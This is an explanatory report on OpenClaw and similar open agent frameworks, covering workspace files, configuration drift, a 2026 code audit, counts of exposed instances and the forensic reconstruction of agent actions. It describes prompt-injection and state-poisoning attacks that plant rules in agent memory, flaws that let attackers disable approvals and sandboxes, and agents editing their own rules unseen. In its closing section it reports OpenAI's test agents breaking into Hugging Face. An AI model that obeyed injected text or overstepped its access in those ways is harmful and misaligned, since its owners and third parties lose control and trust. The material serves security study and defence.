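# Open-source AI agent frameworks: what inspection makes possible and what user customisation puts at risk

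## How open agent frameworks work and what can be inspected

An open agent framework is openly licensed software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging so that the model can act for a user. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent running on such a framework can read its user's email, start programs on the user's computer, post to websites and keep notes for later conversations. The framework calls a separate language model, often a closed commercial one on a company's servers, and this backbone model produces the agent's replies and chooses its actions.

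Each running copy of a framework is called an instance and has its own files, accounts and permissions. The person who sets it up and runs it is its owner. Because the licence is open, anyone can read the program, and owners can change how their copies behave. Most changes need no programming, since the agent takes its character, rules and memory from plain-text files that the owner can open in any text editor. The agent can edit those files too, and text from strangers can end up in them.

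### OpenClaw, from side project to foundation

OpenClaw is the most widely used framework of 2026. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version as Warelay in November 2025, and by January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a trademark complaint, Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, alter and redistribute it as long as they keep the copyright notice.

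The software spread quickly. In February 2026, iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI* relayed Steinberger's own count of more than 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-hosting site GitHub and 2 million visitors in a single week. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code that other people can develop separately. Stars measure interest better than use. The main figure for use comes from the project itself. OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation, from the middle of 2026, reports 4.5 million new "claws" (apparently its word for instances) a week, but gives no method for that number and no count of instances still running.

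In February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. In *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, he explained that he had already given 13 years to one company and did not want to build another, and that he wanted access to the newest models to make an agent that even his mother could use. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the software would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continuing support. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit. By OpenClaw's own account, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI, which is one of the foundation's major donors. The project's independence from OpenAI therefore depends partly on OpenAI keeping its word. The licence is firmer protection because anyone may keep using and changing the versions that are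 already public, whatever the foundation or OpenAI decides later.

By OpenClaw's count, version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, combined the work of 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes). Although anyone may read the code, it is unlikely at this scale that any one person has read all of it.

### The path of one message

Suppose an owner asks the agent on Telegram to answer the landlord's email about the boiler. The message reaches the Gateway, the OpenClaw program that runs continuously on the owner's machine and links chat apps to the agent. The Gateway matches the message to a session, a continuing conversation with its own saved history. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, each session handles one turn at a time, so two messages in the same conversation do not start competing runs.

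Then OpenClaw assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive for this turn. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each request has to include everything relevant. OpenClaw builds a system prompt from its own base text, a list of available skills and the workspace files. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, and the workspace files are plain-text files that hold the agent's identity, rules and memory. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists up to eight workspace files that enter the context on every turn, with a few exceptions. The base text covers things like the available tools and the owner's time zone, and includes a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight.

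The framework sends the whole package to the model provider as an ordinary request over the internet, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. When an instance uses a commercial backbone model, "runs on your own machine" is therefore true only of the framework. The provider receives the owner's instructions and whatever memory and email text the turn requires.

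The model returns either a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its settings, for instance "fetch the latest message from this sender". The model cannot carry out the request itself. OpenClaw checks that the request has the right form and lets any plug-in the owner has installed block it. If none does, OpenClaw runs the tool and returns the result to the model. In the boiler example, one call fetches the landlord's email, adding its text to the context, and another sends the answer. When the model has no more calls to make, OpenClaw delivers the final reply to Telegram and saves the transcript in a database on the owner's machine.

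Editing a workspace file is another tool call in this loop. The tools that let an agent correct a spreadsheet or a report also let it rewrite the file that defines its personality. Because that file is loaded into the context in every later session, whatever the agent writes in it becomes part of its instructions.

### What each file does

SOUL.md sets the agent's personality, values and limits. OpenClaw creates the file at installation, and the default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The template includes instructions to have real opinions, to try to work things out before asking questions, and to behave like a guest with access to someone's private life. Its short list of boundaries includes a rule against leaking private material into shared spaces. The template also invites the agent to revise the file ("This file is yours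 to evolve"), with a request to tell the user about any changes it makes.

OpenClaw's guide to writing a SOUL.md encourages owners to make it sharper than this. It gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, saying such phrases produce "mush", and recommends lines such as "call out bad ideas early". It also warns that personality does not excuse sloppiness, and reserves SOUL.md for voice and stance and AGENTS.md for operating rules. The default files do not follow this division strictly, since SOUL.md includes a list of boundaries.

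AGENTS.md contains the agent's working instructions. Under OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md template*, the agent must not share private data with people or services that the user did not ask for. It must ask for confirmation before destructive actions that the user did not request, and should use the recycle bin rather than delete permanently. The template lists which actions the agent may take freely and which it must ask about first. It also sets rules for group chats, including a limit of one emoji reaction per message. Two smaller files hold the agent's name and the user's preferences.

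MEMORY.md holds the agent's long-term memory, a curated summary of facts and decisions. The agent also keeps a separate file of notes for each day. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* restricts MEMORY.md to private sessions between the agent and its owner, because the file could expose personal details in a group chat.

A skill is an installable add-on made of written instructions, sometimes with programs that run on the owner's machine. Owners can write their own skills or install them from ClawHub, a public registry. To save space, OpenClaw puts only a list of skills and their locations into the context, and the model opens the full instructions when a task needs them. If two skills share a name, the one in the workspace takes precedence over the built-in one, so a file in the workspace can replace a built-in procedure without changing the framework's code.

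Scheduled tasks let the agent act when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw now calls them automations, and the examples in OpenClaw's *Automation* range from a reminder in 20 minutes to an inbox check every half hour. Owners can combine them with standing orders, passages usually kept in AGENTS.md that give the agent permanent authority over an area of work. The default AGENTS.md suggests checking email, calendar and social media mentions two to four times a day, and staying quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent.

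All of these files contain written rules, which are limits the model is asked to follow. An enforced rule is one that software outside the model imposes, for example by requiring approval or by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach. OpenClaw's documentation describes the safety text in the system prompt as "advisory". OpenClaw also warns that although the agent's tools start in the workspace folder, they can still reach other parts of the computer unless the owner has turned sandboxing on.

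Like OpenClaw, Hermes, an agent framework from the AI company Nous Research, uses a SOUL.md file. According to Nous Research's *Use SOUL with Hermes*, the framework scans the owner's file for text that resembles an attack, then completely replaces the built-in description of the agent's identity with it.

### Three sources of change

An instance can come to behave differently because its owner edited something, because the agent edited something, or because content from outside got in.

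Owners' edits are the simplest. An owner can edit the workspace files in OpenClaw's control panel or any text editor, for example to make the agent blunter, give it authority over a mailbox, or delete a rule.

OpenClaw agents are designed to edit their own files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a Northeastern University research group that has run such agents, describes how they install tools they need, fix bugs they meet and write down what they learn. Under the default AGENTS.md, an agent that has learned a lesson should update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill, and a scheduled task should merge recent notes into the long-term files every few days. The agent can also revise MEMORY.md without asking. SOUL.md includes a request to notify the user of changes to that file, but the default AGENTS.md has no such request for changes to itself, although it holds the operating rules. OpenClaw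 does enforce some protection for settings outside the workspace. In the May 2026 version, its tool for changing its own configuration rejected changes to the settings that govern approval for running commands.

Outside content reaches an agent through emails, web pages, group chats and skills. The model receives this content as text in the same context as its owner's instructions, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it treats them as its user's orders. The attack may end with the session, but it persists if the agent copies the hostile text into its memory or rules. Planting false or hostile content in files that an agent will load in later sessions is called state poisoning. Saved notes make an agent more useful because they shape its later behaviour, which also exposes it to this kind of attack.

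In practice, a single change can have several sources. An owner may choose to install a skill, the skill may contain a stranger's instructions, and the agent may follow them by editing AGENTS.md. The owner would then find a new line in the file, with nothing in it to show whose idea it was. A version history helps, and OpenClaw sets up a git repository for each new workspace if the owner's machine has git, the standard program for recording changes to files. But OpenClaw leaves the timing of saved versions to the owner's instructions and habits, so the history could be anything from full to empty. The default rules allow the agent to record its own changes without asking.

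Configuration drift is change in an agent's workspace files or settings that its owner did not knowingly decide on. An owner who asks the agent to remember a preference for short emails has decided on the resulting edit, even though the agent makes it. But if the agent concludes by itself that it should argue more and writes that into SOUL.md, the file has drifted. Notifying the owner makes such a change visible, but an owner who never reads the notice has hardly decided on the change. Drift isn't always harmful, and much of it is probably trivial, such as a note about which printer works, but it leaves the owner's understanding of the agent out of date.

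Starting points also differ because the project revises its defaults. The July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contained the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." By November that line had been removed. The July version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* required the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets, public posts or anything else that left the machine. The November version lets the agent send whatever the user asked for and requires it to ask only before actions the user did not request. There is a good case for the change, since an owner who has just said "send it" does not want to be asked again. But it relies more on the model's judgement of what the user asked for, which prompt injection attacks try to manipulate. OpenClaw's setup command does not overwrite existing files, so an instance from July ordinarily keeps the July wording, and two owners who have never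 edited their files can be running agents with different rules about email.

### Who can see what

Inspectability is how much of an agent's code, workspace files, activity records or model a person can read. It depends on the software and on who is looking. The table compares how much can be inspected by the general public, the owner, and a person affected by the agent, such as the landlord who receives its email or someone it writes about in public.

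| What might be inspected | Everyone | The owner | A person affected by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework code | Yes, on GitHub | Yes, including changes made to this copy | The public code, but not changes made to this copy |
| Workspace files | Only the default templates | Yes, to read and to edit | No, unless the owner shares them |
| Activity records | No | Yes, on the owner's machine | Only the messages or posts that reached them |
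| Backbone model | No, if it is closed; the weights, if they are public | The choice of model and its output; otherwise the same as everyone | Often not even its name |

Only the framework code is open to everyone. This is useful because a flaw in the code affects every copy that shares it, and anyone can find and report it. But the code is mostly the same from one instance to the next, while the files that make one agent polite and another aggressive sit on private machines. OpenClaw sensibly advises owners to keep those files private, and to put any backup in a private repository, because they contain personal information. As a result, someone an agent writes to, such as a landlord, cannot check the files to find out why it wrote what it did.

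The owner can see far more, though with some gaps. The text the model receives can differ from the SOUL.md file on disk, because OpenClaw cuts off long files, by default at 20,000 characters each, and an add-on script can replace SOUL.md while the context is being put together. The `/context list` command shows how much each file contributed. Activity records are fuller, since the transcripts cover messages and tool calls, but they are stored in a database outside the workspace, so a backup of the workspace alone leaves them out.

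Most owners know little about the backbone model. They can read their instruction and the model's answer, but cannot see how one led to the other. An owner can use a model with public weights, the numbers that training produces. OpenClaw's foundation points to NemoClaw, a package from the chip maker Nvidia that installs OpenClaw and Nvidia's open Nemotron models on the owner's own hardware. This keeps the data on that hardware and lets researchers examine the model directly, but the weights are billions of numbers and do not give the owner a readable explanation.

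### How closed agents differ

Users can customise closed agents too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write standing instructions for what it calls routines. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* defines a routine as a saved configuration of a prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connections to other services, which runs on a schedule or in response to an event. This is close to an OpenClaw automation with a standing order. Much of what goes wrong with open frameworks can also go wrong with closed agents, because a user can write a bad instruction and a stranger can try to insert one.

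The difference is who controls the machine and the program. Anthropic manages the infrastructure that routines run on, so it can impose limits that no user's prompt can remove, keep its own records of what ran, and stop every routine at once. Nobody has this kind of control over an OpenClaw owner, and the foundation presents that as the point of the project, with the slogan "Your agent, your machine, your rules." OpenClaw enforces tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing, but according to its documentation, operators can disable them "by design". The licence also permits owners to change the program itself, so one with some programming skill can delete the safety reminder from the base text or remove the code behind a restriction.

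No company can switch off every copy either. If the foundation closed its website and repository, existing instances and forks would keep running. A model provider has more leverage because it can refuse requests from an instance that misbehaves, but the owner can then connect another provider's model or one that runs at home. Similarly, when the maintainers fix a flaw, an instance is protected only after it is updated. The standing instructions in OpenClaw's May 2026 system prompt allowed the agent to run an update only when the user explicitly asked for one.

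## The 2026 security audit of OpenClaw's public code

In 2026, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw's public code with the help of AI models and confirmed 24 flaws. The project released its fixes before it published an account of the audit in September.

The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits and OpenAI launched on 22 June 2026 to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. Trail of Bits offers each project it selects a week of one engineer's time, including written fixes, and OpenAI gives the maintainers (the people who look after the code) six months of ChatGPT Pro. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week and led to 64 proposed code changes.

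### AI search and human review

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of the project's own recap, so its figures are second-hand. It lists 24 flaws, of which 2 were of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. None was critical. The project handled them in 27 private advisories, which are reports kept from public view while maintainers work on a fix. ClawBeat does not explain why there were three more advisories than flaws, but some may have been duplicates.

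The fixes went into two releases, 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS. The first is the version the project calls OpenClaw 2.0, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw rolls out system-wide overhaul, updates security controls across agent platform* (2026). LTS stands for long-term support, a branch for people who want repairs without frequent new features. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August and ClawBeat's summary of the recap is dated 21 September, so owners had about three weeks to update before the project drew attention to the flaws. According to ClawBeat, the project repaired all "actionable" issues, so the maintainers may have chosen not to act on some findings.

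The search relied partly on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and specialists at Trail of Bits then reviewed the results. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the same division of labour for the whole programme. Human review is included because a model can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and someone has to spend time checking it.

In a post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger counted 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Reports labelled "critical" were invalid more often than the rest, at 95 out of 109. Some of these described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended function.

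The project wrote a file called SECURITY.md to sort such reports. It sets out whom the software trusts and what it is supposed to do. Reviewers need this because behaviour that is a flaw in one program can be the purpose of another. Trail of Bits quotes one maintainer who complained that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". The firm chose the testimonials on its page, so they are likely to flatter it, but this complaint is consistent with Steinberger's numbers.

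OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, as Steinberger's employer and a donor to the foundation. It also gives the project free use of its models, which Patch the Planet advertises. Trail of Bits is a separate company, but it runs the programme jointly with OpenAI, and the detailed results reached the public through OpenClaw. Nothing here suggests that anyone hid a flaw, but outsiders have to rely on severity ratings from parties who would like them to be low. Because the code is public, another firm could repeat the work without permission, although it would have to pay for the engineers.

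### Permissions that get lost on the way

ClawBeat lists several recurring kinds of flaw. In one, permissions fail to carry through a chain of agent requests. Suppose a small company has one agent in its group chat. The owner may use it for anything, but a colleague, Dana, may use it only to look things up.

1. Dana asks the agent to compare three suppliers and delete the old price list. OpenClaw recognises her and attaches her limits to the request.
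2. The agent splits up the job and starts a second session to handle part of it.
3. The software passes the task to the second session but leaves out Dana's limits. As far as the second session can tell, the request comes from the agent itself, which has the owner's full permissions.
4. The second session checks those permissions, finds them sufficient and deletes the price list.

Each check is correct given the information it has, but the record of who made the request is lost when one session hands the task to another. To fix this, developers have to pass the requester's limits along with the task, so that no later session can do more than the person who started the task is allowed to do.

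An agent can also keep using a permission after it has been withdrawn. If the owner removes Dana's access at noon while a job she started at eleven is still running, software that checks only at the start will let the job continue. One check is usually enough for an ordinary web request, which is over in a second, but an agent may work for hours. According to ClawBeat's summary, long-running agents need fresh permission checks as they work, so that withdrawing access also stops jobs already in progress.

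Two other recurring problems were related. The code sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, and a block on one name might not cover the others. The software also sometimes checked one action or resource and then used a different one. Researchers had already found flaws of this second kind. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks flaws in the software it packages, lists one that let a less trusted caller exceed its approved permissions because two parts of OpenClaw were running with different settings. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms, describes four more in OpenClaw's approval system. In each, the computer could run something other than what the user had approved.

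How much this matters depends on who uses the agent. Steinberger says OpenClaw is built for "one trusted person per agent", and that most of the hardening work addresses multi-user threats that most users never face. A person who runs an agent on a spare laptop and is the only one giving it instructions faces little risk from someone like Dana. But Steinberger also says that companies now run the software in production, and they are more likely to have someone like Dana among the people who use the agent.

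### Flaws that outsiders found first

The audit came after months of unpaid or self-interested scrutiny. The best-known early flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by the security company depthfirst, explains that the company's automated system found the flaw by reading the public code. The system connected three steps in separate files. Each step was harmless by itself, but together they could send an attacker the owner's access token, which gives control of an instance. A researcher at the company then combined this flaw with a second one and showed that visiting a malicious web page could be enough to let an attacker take over the computer.

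The stolen token also gave an attacker the owner's authority to turn off command approvals and sandboxing, so these enforced rules could not restrain the attacker.

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) dates the discovery to late January, and Techzine gives 29 January as the release date of the corrected version, 2026.1.29. depthfirst says the project fixed the problem quickly but does not give the date of its own report. The fix therefore probably took a matter of days. Another person had independently reported the same bug.

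In February the firm Oasis Security found a different flaw, which it named ClawJacked. A malicious website could take control of an agent on a visitor's own computer, because OpenClaw relaxed some of its protections for connections that appeared to come from the same machine. The attack did not require any add-on. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) reports that OpenClaw released a fix in less than 24 hours, as version 2026.2.25 on 26 February, and TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* gives the same interval. Different companies reported ClawJacked and CVE-2026-25253, and the fixes came four weeks apart, although Li and colleagues treat them as one flaw.

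The project's response to reported flaws was not always as quick or as clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* covers seven flaws that Endor Labs, another security company, found in February. The project had patched six of them, and the magazine could not establish whether anyone was working on the seventh.

### Why a published fix is not an installed one

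When a fix is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack instances that still run the old version. In April 2026, OpenClaw released patches on a Sunday, but the formal catalogue entry did not appear until the Tuesday. *Here's why it's prudent for OpenClaw users to assume compromise* (2026) points out that this gave alert attackers two days before most users would have known to update. Attackers had already shown they could move at this speed. Cheek (2026), in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, dates the first attacks to within 72 hours of the software's wide adoption in January.

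Each owner is left to install updates, and Claw Times reports that patching has been uneven. According to HEAL Security, the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard found that 78% of the instances it could see on the internet after the January fixes still ran older versions under the names Clawdbot or Moltbot.

In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, Cruz expected Moltbot installations to decline once the project had become OpenClaw, but their number rose. Some people were apparently installing the old version afresh rather than just being slow to update, and Cruz found no explanation. The older versions were a particularly bad choice because owners could set them up with no password or token, an option that the first release under the OpenClaw name removed.

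Warnings have had limited effect. According to SecurityWeek, Alex Polyakov, founder of the security firm Adversa AI, gave up hoping that more advisories would solve the problem and wrote a free tool that checks individual installations. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* advises non-technical users to wait for a more mature version before giving an agent broad access to their accounts.

### Counting the exposed instances

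An instance is exposed when a stranger on the internet can reach its control page. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that studies cyberattacks, reports that a researcher found hundreds of such pages on 25 January. Later counts, which measure different things, range from 679 to more than 780,000.

TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports that Bitsight saw 679 exposed instances on 27 January and that the number "had climbed to 31,674" by 8 February. Cruz describes the total of more than 30,000 as cumulative. Bitsight scanned the internet every day for instances on OpenClaw's default port and added up all the distinct ones it had seen, including any that had since been deleted. The 47-fold rise therefore doesn't show how much the number online grew. Adoption did grow fast, though, and Bitsight's daily count rose by 177% from 27 to 28 January alone.

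Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, used another method in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, counting control pages on any port by their title. longform.social repeats a later Censys figure and explains that the company identifies applications from several features of their responses.

SecurityScorecard's live dashboard of exposed OpenClaw deployments updates every 15 minutes, according to the company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, so writers who consulted it at different times got different numbers. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, noted a sharp jump over counts from the same day. Penligent, a security vendor, traces the widely repeated figure of 220,000 to a reading of this dashboard by the site HackMag. The Russian magazine Xakep gives a still higher number.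 Li and colleagues did not count deployments themselves and cite public reports.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | What the number represents |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 679 | Bitsight's figure for the day, in TechTarget |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages that Censys identified by title |
| 27 January to 8 February | 31,674 | Bitsight's running total of distinct instances on the default port |
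| 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's count, in Constantinescu |
| After the 135,000 reading | Over 220,000 | A later reading of SecurityScorecard's dashboard, in Penligent |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Public reports, in Li and colleagues |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys's later count, in longform.social |
| May | Over 780,000 | SecurityScorecard's count, in Xakep |

The dates of the counts explain much of the rise in January and February, but not the gap in late March, when one count was eight times the other in roughly the same week. Different methods must account for most of that gap. If the larger tallies include instances that have since gone offline, as Bitsight's did, the gap would grow every week. The 15-minute updates don't show whether the tallies include them, because a running total can be updated just as often. The smaller Censys figure is probably the better guide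 to how many instances were online at the end of March, and the larger ones are safer to treat as a rough upper limit.

Most of the exposed instances that Censys found still required a token. Xakep reports that Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln checked a few dozen by hand and found eight with no protection. Others had very little, since OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password when Cruz tried it. Claw Times cites a SecurityScorecard figure of 15,200 instances that attackers could take over through known flaws.

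Sources disagree about whose fault the exposure was. Techzine, following SecurityScorecard, blames a default setting that made OpenClaw listen on every network. Censys states that OpenClaw listened only on the owner's own machine by default. Cruz's description of the installation suggests that owners' choices mattered in either case. During setup, owners choose where the agent should listen, and those who want to reach it from a phone pick the wider option. OpenClaw then blocks the connection and shows an error message that includes the name of a setting that relaxes the check, and many people changed that setting.

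All these counts miss the instances that outsiders cannot reach directly, on home computers behind a router. ClawJacked and the full version of the depthfirst attack worked against those instances by going through the owner's web browser. Nobody knows how many of them have the fixes.

### Whether many readers make the code safer

Steinberger argues in his post that "being open is why we got safer quickly, in public". The general argument is that many people can read public code, so one of them will notice a flaw and tell the maintainers. OpenClaw's first months partly support this. depthfirst could run its system on the code without permission, and a second person independently found the same bug. By the end of April the project had published 535 advisories, and outsiders can check each one against the corrected code.

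Attackers can also read OpenClaw's public code. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy instance and monitored its visitors. Some tried prompt injection, but the more capable ones ignored the AI and directly targeted functions in OpenClaw's code. The researchers concluded that these attackers had "read the source" and were not guessing.

Anyone can read OpenClaw's public code, but finding its flaws takes skill and time. Someone who had checked the three files behind CVE-2026-25253 one at a time would have found nothing wrong with any of them. Endor Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine that flaws in agent frameworks often span several components, and that standard scanning tools do not follow the path from a model's output to the tool it triggers. The people who can do this work also have other code to review. AISLE, whose AI system looks for vulnerabilities, calls itself the top source of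 OpenClaw disclosures, but it still spends most of its time on older targets such as the Linux kernel.

Companies with a stake in the result paid for much of the code reading that did happen. Steinberger writes that most of his maintainers have day jobs, and he credits Tencent with full-time staff and Nvidia with engineering time. The audit is some evidence against relying on volunteers, since Trail of Bits found 24 more flaws after months of public attention. A few of these may have been in code too new for anyone to have had much chance to read it. Finding a flaw also does not always lead to a repair. Li and colleagues argue that OpenClaw's worst problems come from its design, such as mixing instructions and outside text in the same context, and that patches do not change the design.

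Companies with closed products can commission audits too. Trail of Bits has audited Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, and WhatsApp's Private Inference feature. But a full review of a closed product's code needs the owner's permission, whereas anyone with the money can order one for OpenClaw.

Outsiders can also test a closed service without seeing its code. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how a security team combined two flaws on 25 July 2026 to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. OpenAI confirmed a fix for its part about 14 hours after the first report. OpenClaw responded to ClawJacked in a similar time, but OpenAI's fix took effect for every user at once. The other flaw was in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's help forum and that many organisations host themselves. Discourse had a fix within days, and Hacktron urges everyone who runs their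 own copy to rebuild it.

AI models are making it easier for both defenders and attackers to inspect code, and repairs are not keeping up. Trail of Bits counts 2,055 reported issues across the 72 codebases in Patch the Planet. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 472 of them, and 1,376 have no patch yet. OpenClaw handled its 24 issues much better, but anyone with a capable model and a copy of the code can now search for more.

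## Reconstructing what an agent did from the files on its owner's machine

A code audit can reveal ways an agent could go wrong, but not what a particular instance did or why. To establish that, an investigator needs the records on the owner's machine. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) catalogued these records for OpenClaw in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. The study, which first appeared in April, is to their knowledge the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

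### A disk image after every action

The two researchers first used OpenClaw's public code to find out where the program should store its data and in what format. They then installed a version from early February on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one) and gave the agent ordinary jobs. They sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start subagents, which are temporary helper sessions that each handle part of a task.

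After each action, the researchers saved a copy of the whole disk and compared it with the previous copy. After filtering out the operating system's own activity, they could see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They then opened those files and checked the contents against what they had typed. An investigator can use the finished catalogue of these traces on a machine whose history is unknown.

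Most of the records are in one hidden folder in the owner's home directory. The most useful are the session transcripts, which contain the messages, the model's replies, every tool call and any reasoning the model provider sent back. The folder also has the settings file and older copies of it, the memory files, a database for searching those memories, the scheduled tasks with a history of each run, and files people sent to the agent. It also contains the access keys for the owner's chat accounts and model provider, which the owner should remove before giving the folder to someone else for help.

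Gruber and Hilgert also released a free program that merges the logs, transcripts and settings changes into one timeline. Some of their catalogue is already out of date, because the version of OpenClaw they examined kept each transcript as a text file and OpenClaw now uses a database. They tested only on Linux and did not look at network traffic or the computer's working memory.

### Which record answers which question

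| Question | Where to look | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the instruction? | The transcript, where a Telegram message includes the sender's name, account number and the time | Not every chat service supplies these details |
| What text did the model receive? | The transcript, and a report listing the workspace files that OpenClaw loaded | OpenClaw does not save the full text, and the report may be missing or cover only the latest state |
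| Which tool ran? | The tool call with its settings, and a matching result with the time and any error | Someone may have edited the transcript |
| When did a file change? | The agent's edits in the transcript, the date on the file, and older copies of the settings | An owner's edits in a text editor do not appear in the transcript |
| Did the agent act without a request? | The run history of scheduled tasks, and the records of subagents | OpenClaw may delete its list of subagent runs soon after they finish |

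The transcript can also contain much more than the owner saw. With some models, OpenClaw sends only the final answer to the chat app and keeps the reasoning and tool details on disk. An agent could therefore send private data elsewhere while completing a harmless task, with no sign of this in the chat.

### Tracing one unwanted email

Suppose an owner finds that her agent has emailed a folder of invoices to an address she does not recognise. She starts with the tool call that sent the email, which includes the address and the attachments. The result has the same identifier as the call and shows whether the email went out. She then reads backwards through the transcript to find what led to the call.

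If the nearest earlier message came from her own Telegram account and read "send the March invoices to the bookkeeper", the email traces back to her order, even if the agent chose the wrong bookkeeper. Gruber and Hilgert would classify this as the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous instruction. They distinguish it from actions the user directly ordered and actions the agent started by itself, and they have another category for actions that nobody can classify.

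There may be no such message. If a scheduled task started the session, its run history will have an entry for that time. If a subagent sent the email, its transcript will begin with an instruction labelled "user", although the main agent wrote it. An investigator who trusted that label would wrongly blame the owner for the instruction. OpenClaw's session records may identify the session that started the subagent, so the investigator can check that session next.

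Say the search leads to a scheduled task, and the model's reasoning mentions a rule in AGENTS.md about copying invoices to this address. The owner does not remember writing it, so she searches older transcripts for the moment when the rule entered the file. She has to check shell commands as well as ordinary edits, because an agent can change a file either way. What she finds will point to one of several origins:

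- The agent added the rule three weeks ago, just after it opened a supplier's email containing almost the same sentence. This is probably state poisoning by outside content.
- The agent added the rule, but nobody had asked for it and nothing it had read resembles it. This looks like a self-edit, and so like configuration drift.
- No transcript contains the edit. The owner may have made it herself and forgotten, or another program may have changed the file. The date on the file gives only the most recent change.

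Some of these findings are better supported than others. A successful tool result is strong evidence that the email went out. The link between the supplier's email and the rule is an inference from timing and wording, although a good one if the sentences match closely.

### Where the trail stops

OpenClaw keeps its running logs in a temporary folder, and when it starts, it deletes any that are more than 24 hours old. An owner who restarts the agent before copying these logs can destroy evidence by accident. The text of a deleted conversation stays on the disk until someone deletes the file itself, because OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from its index.

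The owner can edit all of these files, and so can an agent with enough access to the machine. The running logs offer a partial check because they list tool calls separately. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that the transcript was altered, and the researchers' program looks for such mismatches. But the check works only while the logs exist, and it fails if someone edits both records consistently.

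The model's reasoning is harder to recover because much of it never reaches the owner's machine. OpenClaw saves whatever the provider returns, and the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries and an encrypted version of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model informative. They also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often omits the cues that shaped its answer. In the invoice case, reasoning that mentions AGENTS.md is a useful lead, but the supplier's email could still have influenced the model even if the reasoning never mentions it.

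An investigator who gives the agent the same task again may not see the same behaviour. When the researchers repeated their own experiments, they could not make OpenClaw behave identically, even after holding constant every variable they controlled. The same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes changed HEARTBEAT.md, a file of things for the agent to check regularly. A model's output is partly random, the text it receives varies slightly between runs, and outside services do not always give the same response. Settings files and folder layout stayed the same each time, while the model's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied. Many reruns could therefore show how often the rule leads to the unwanted email, but not prove that it did so on the day.

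Even this incomplete trail exists only because OpenClaw's developers chose to save transcripts. An earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source agent framework, recovered no structured record of tool calls, partly because AutoGen's developers had phased out the relevant logging.

### How the facts about OpenAI's agents became public

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither company had a full account at first, because Hugging Face had records from its own servers while OpenAI had its agents' transcripts.

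Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. The company first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which the company says it recovered the agents' logs from a code sandbox they had used and matched them with its own logs.

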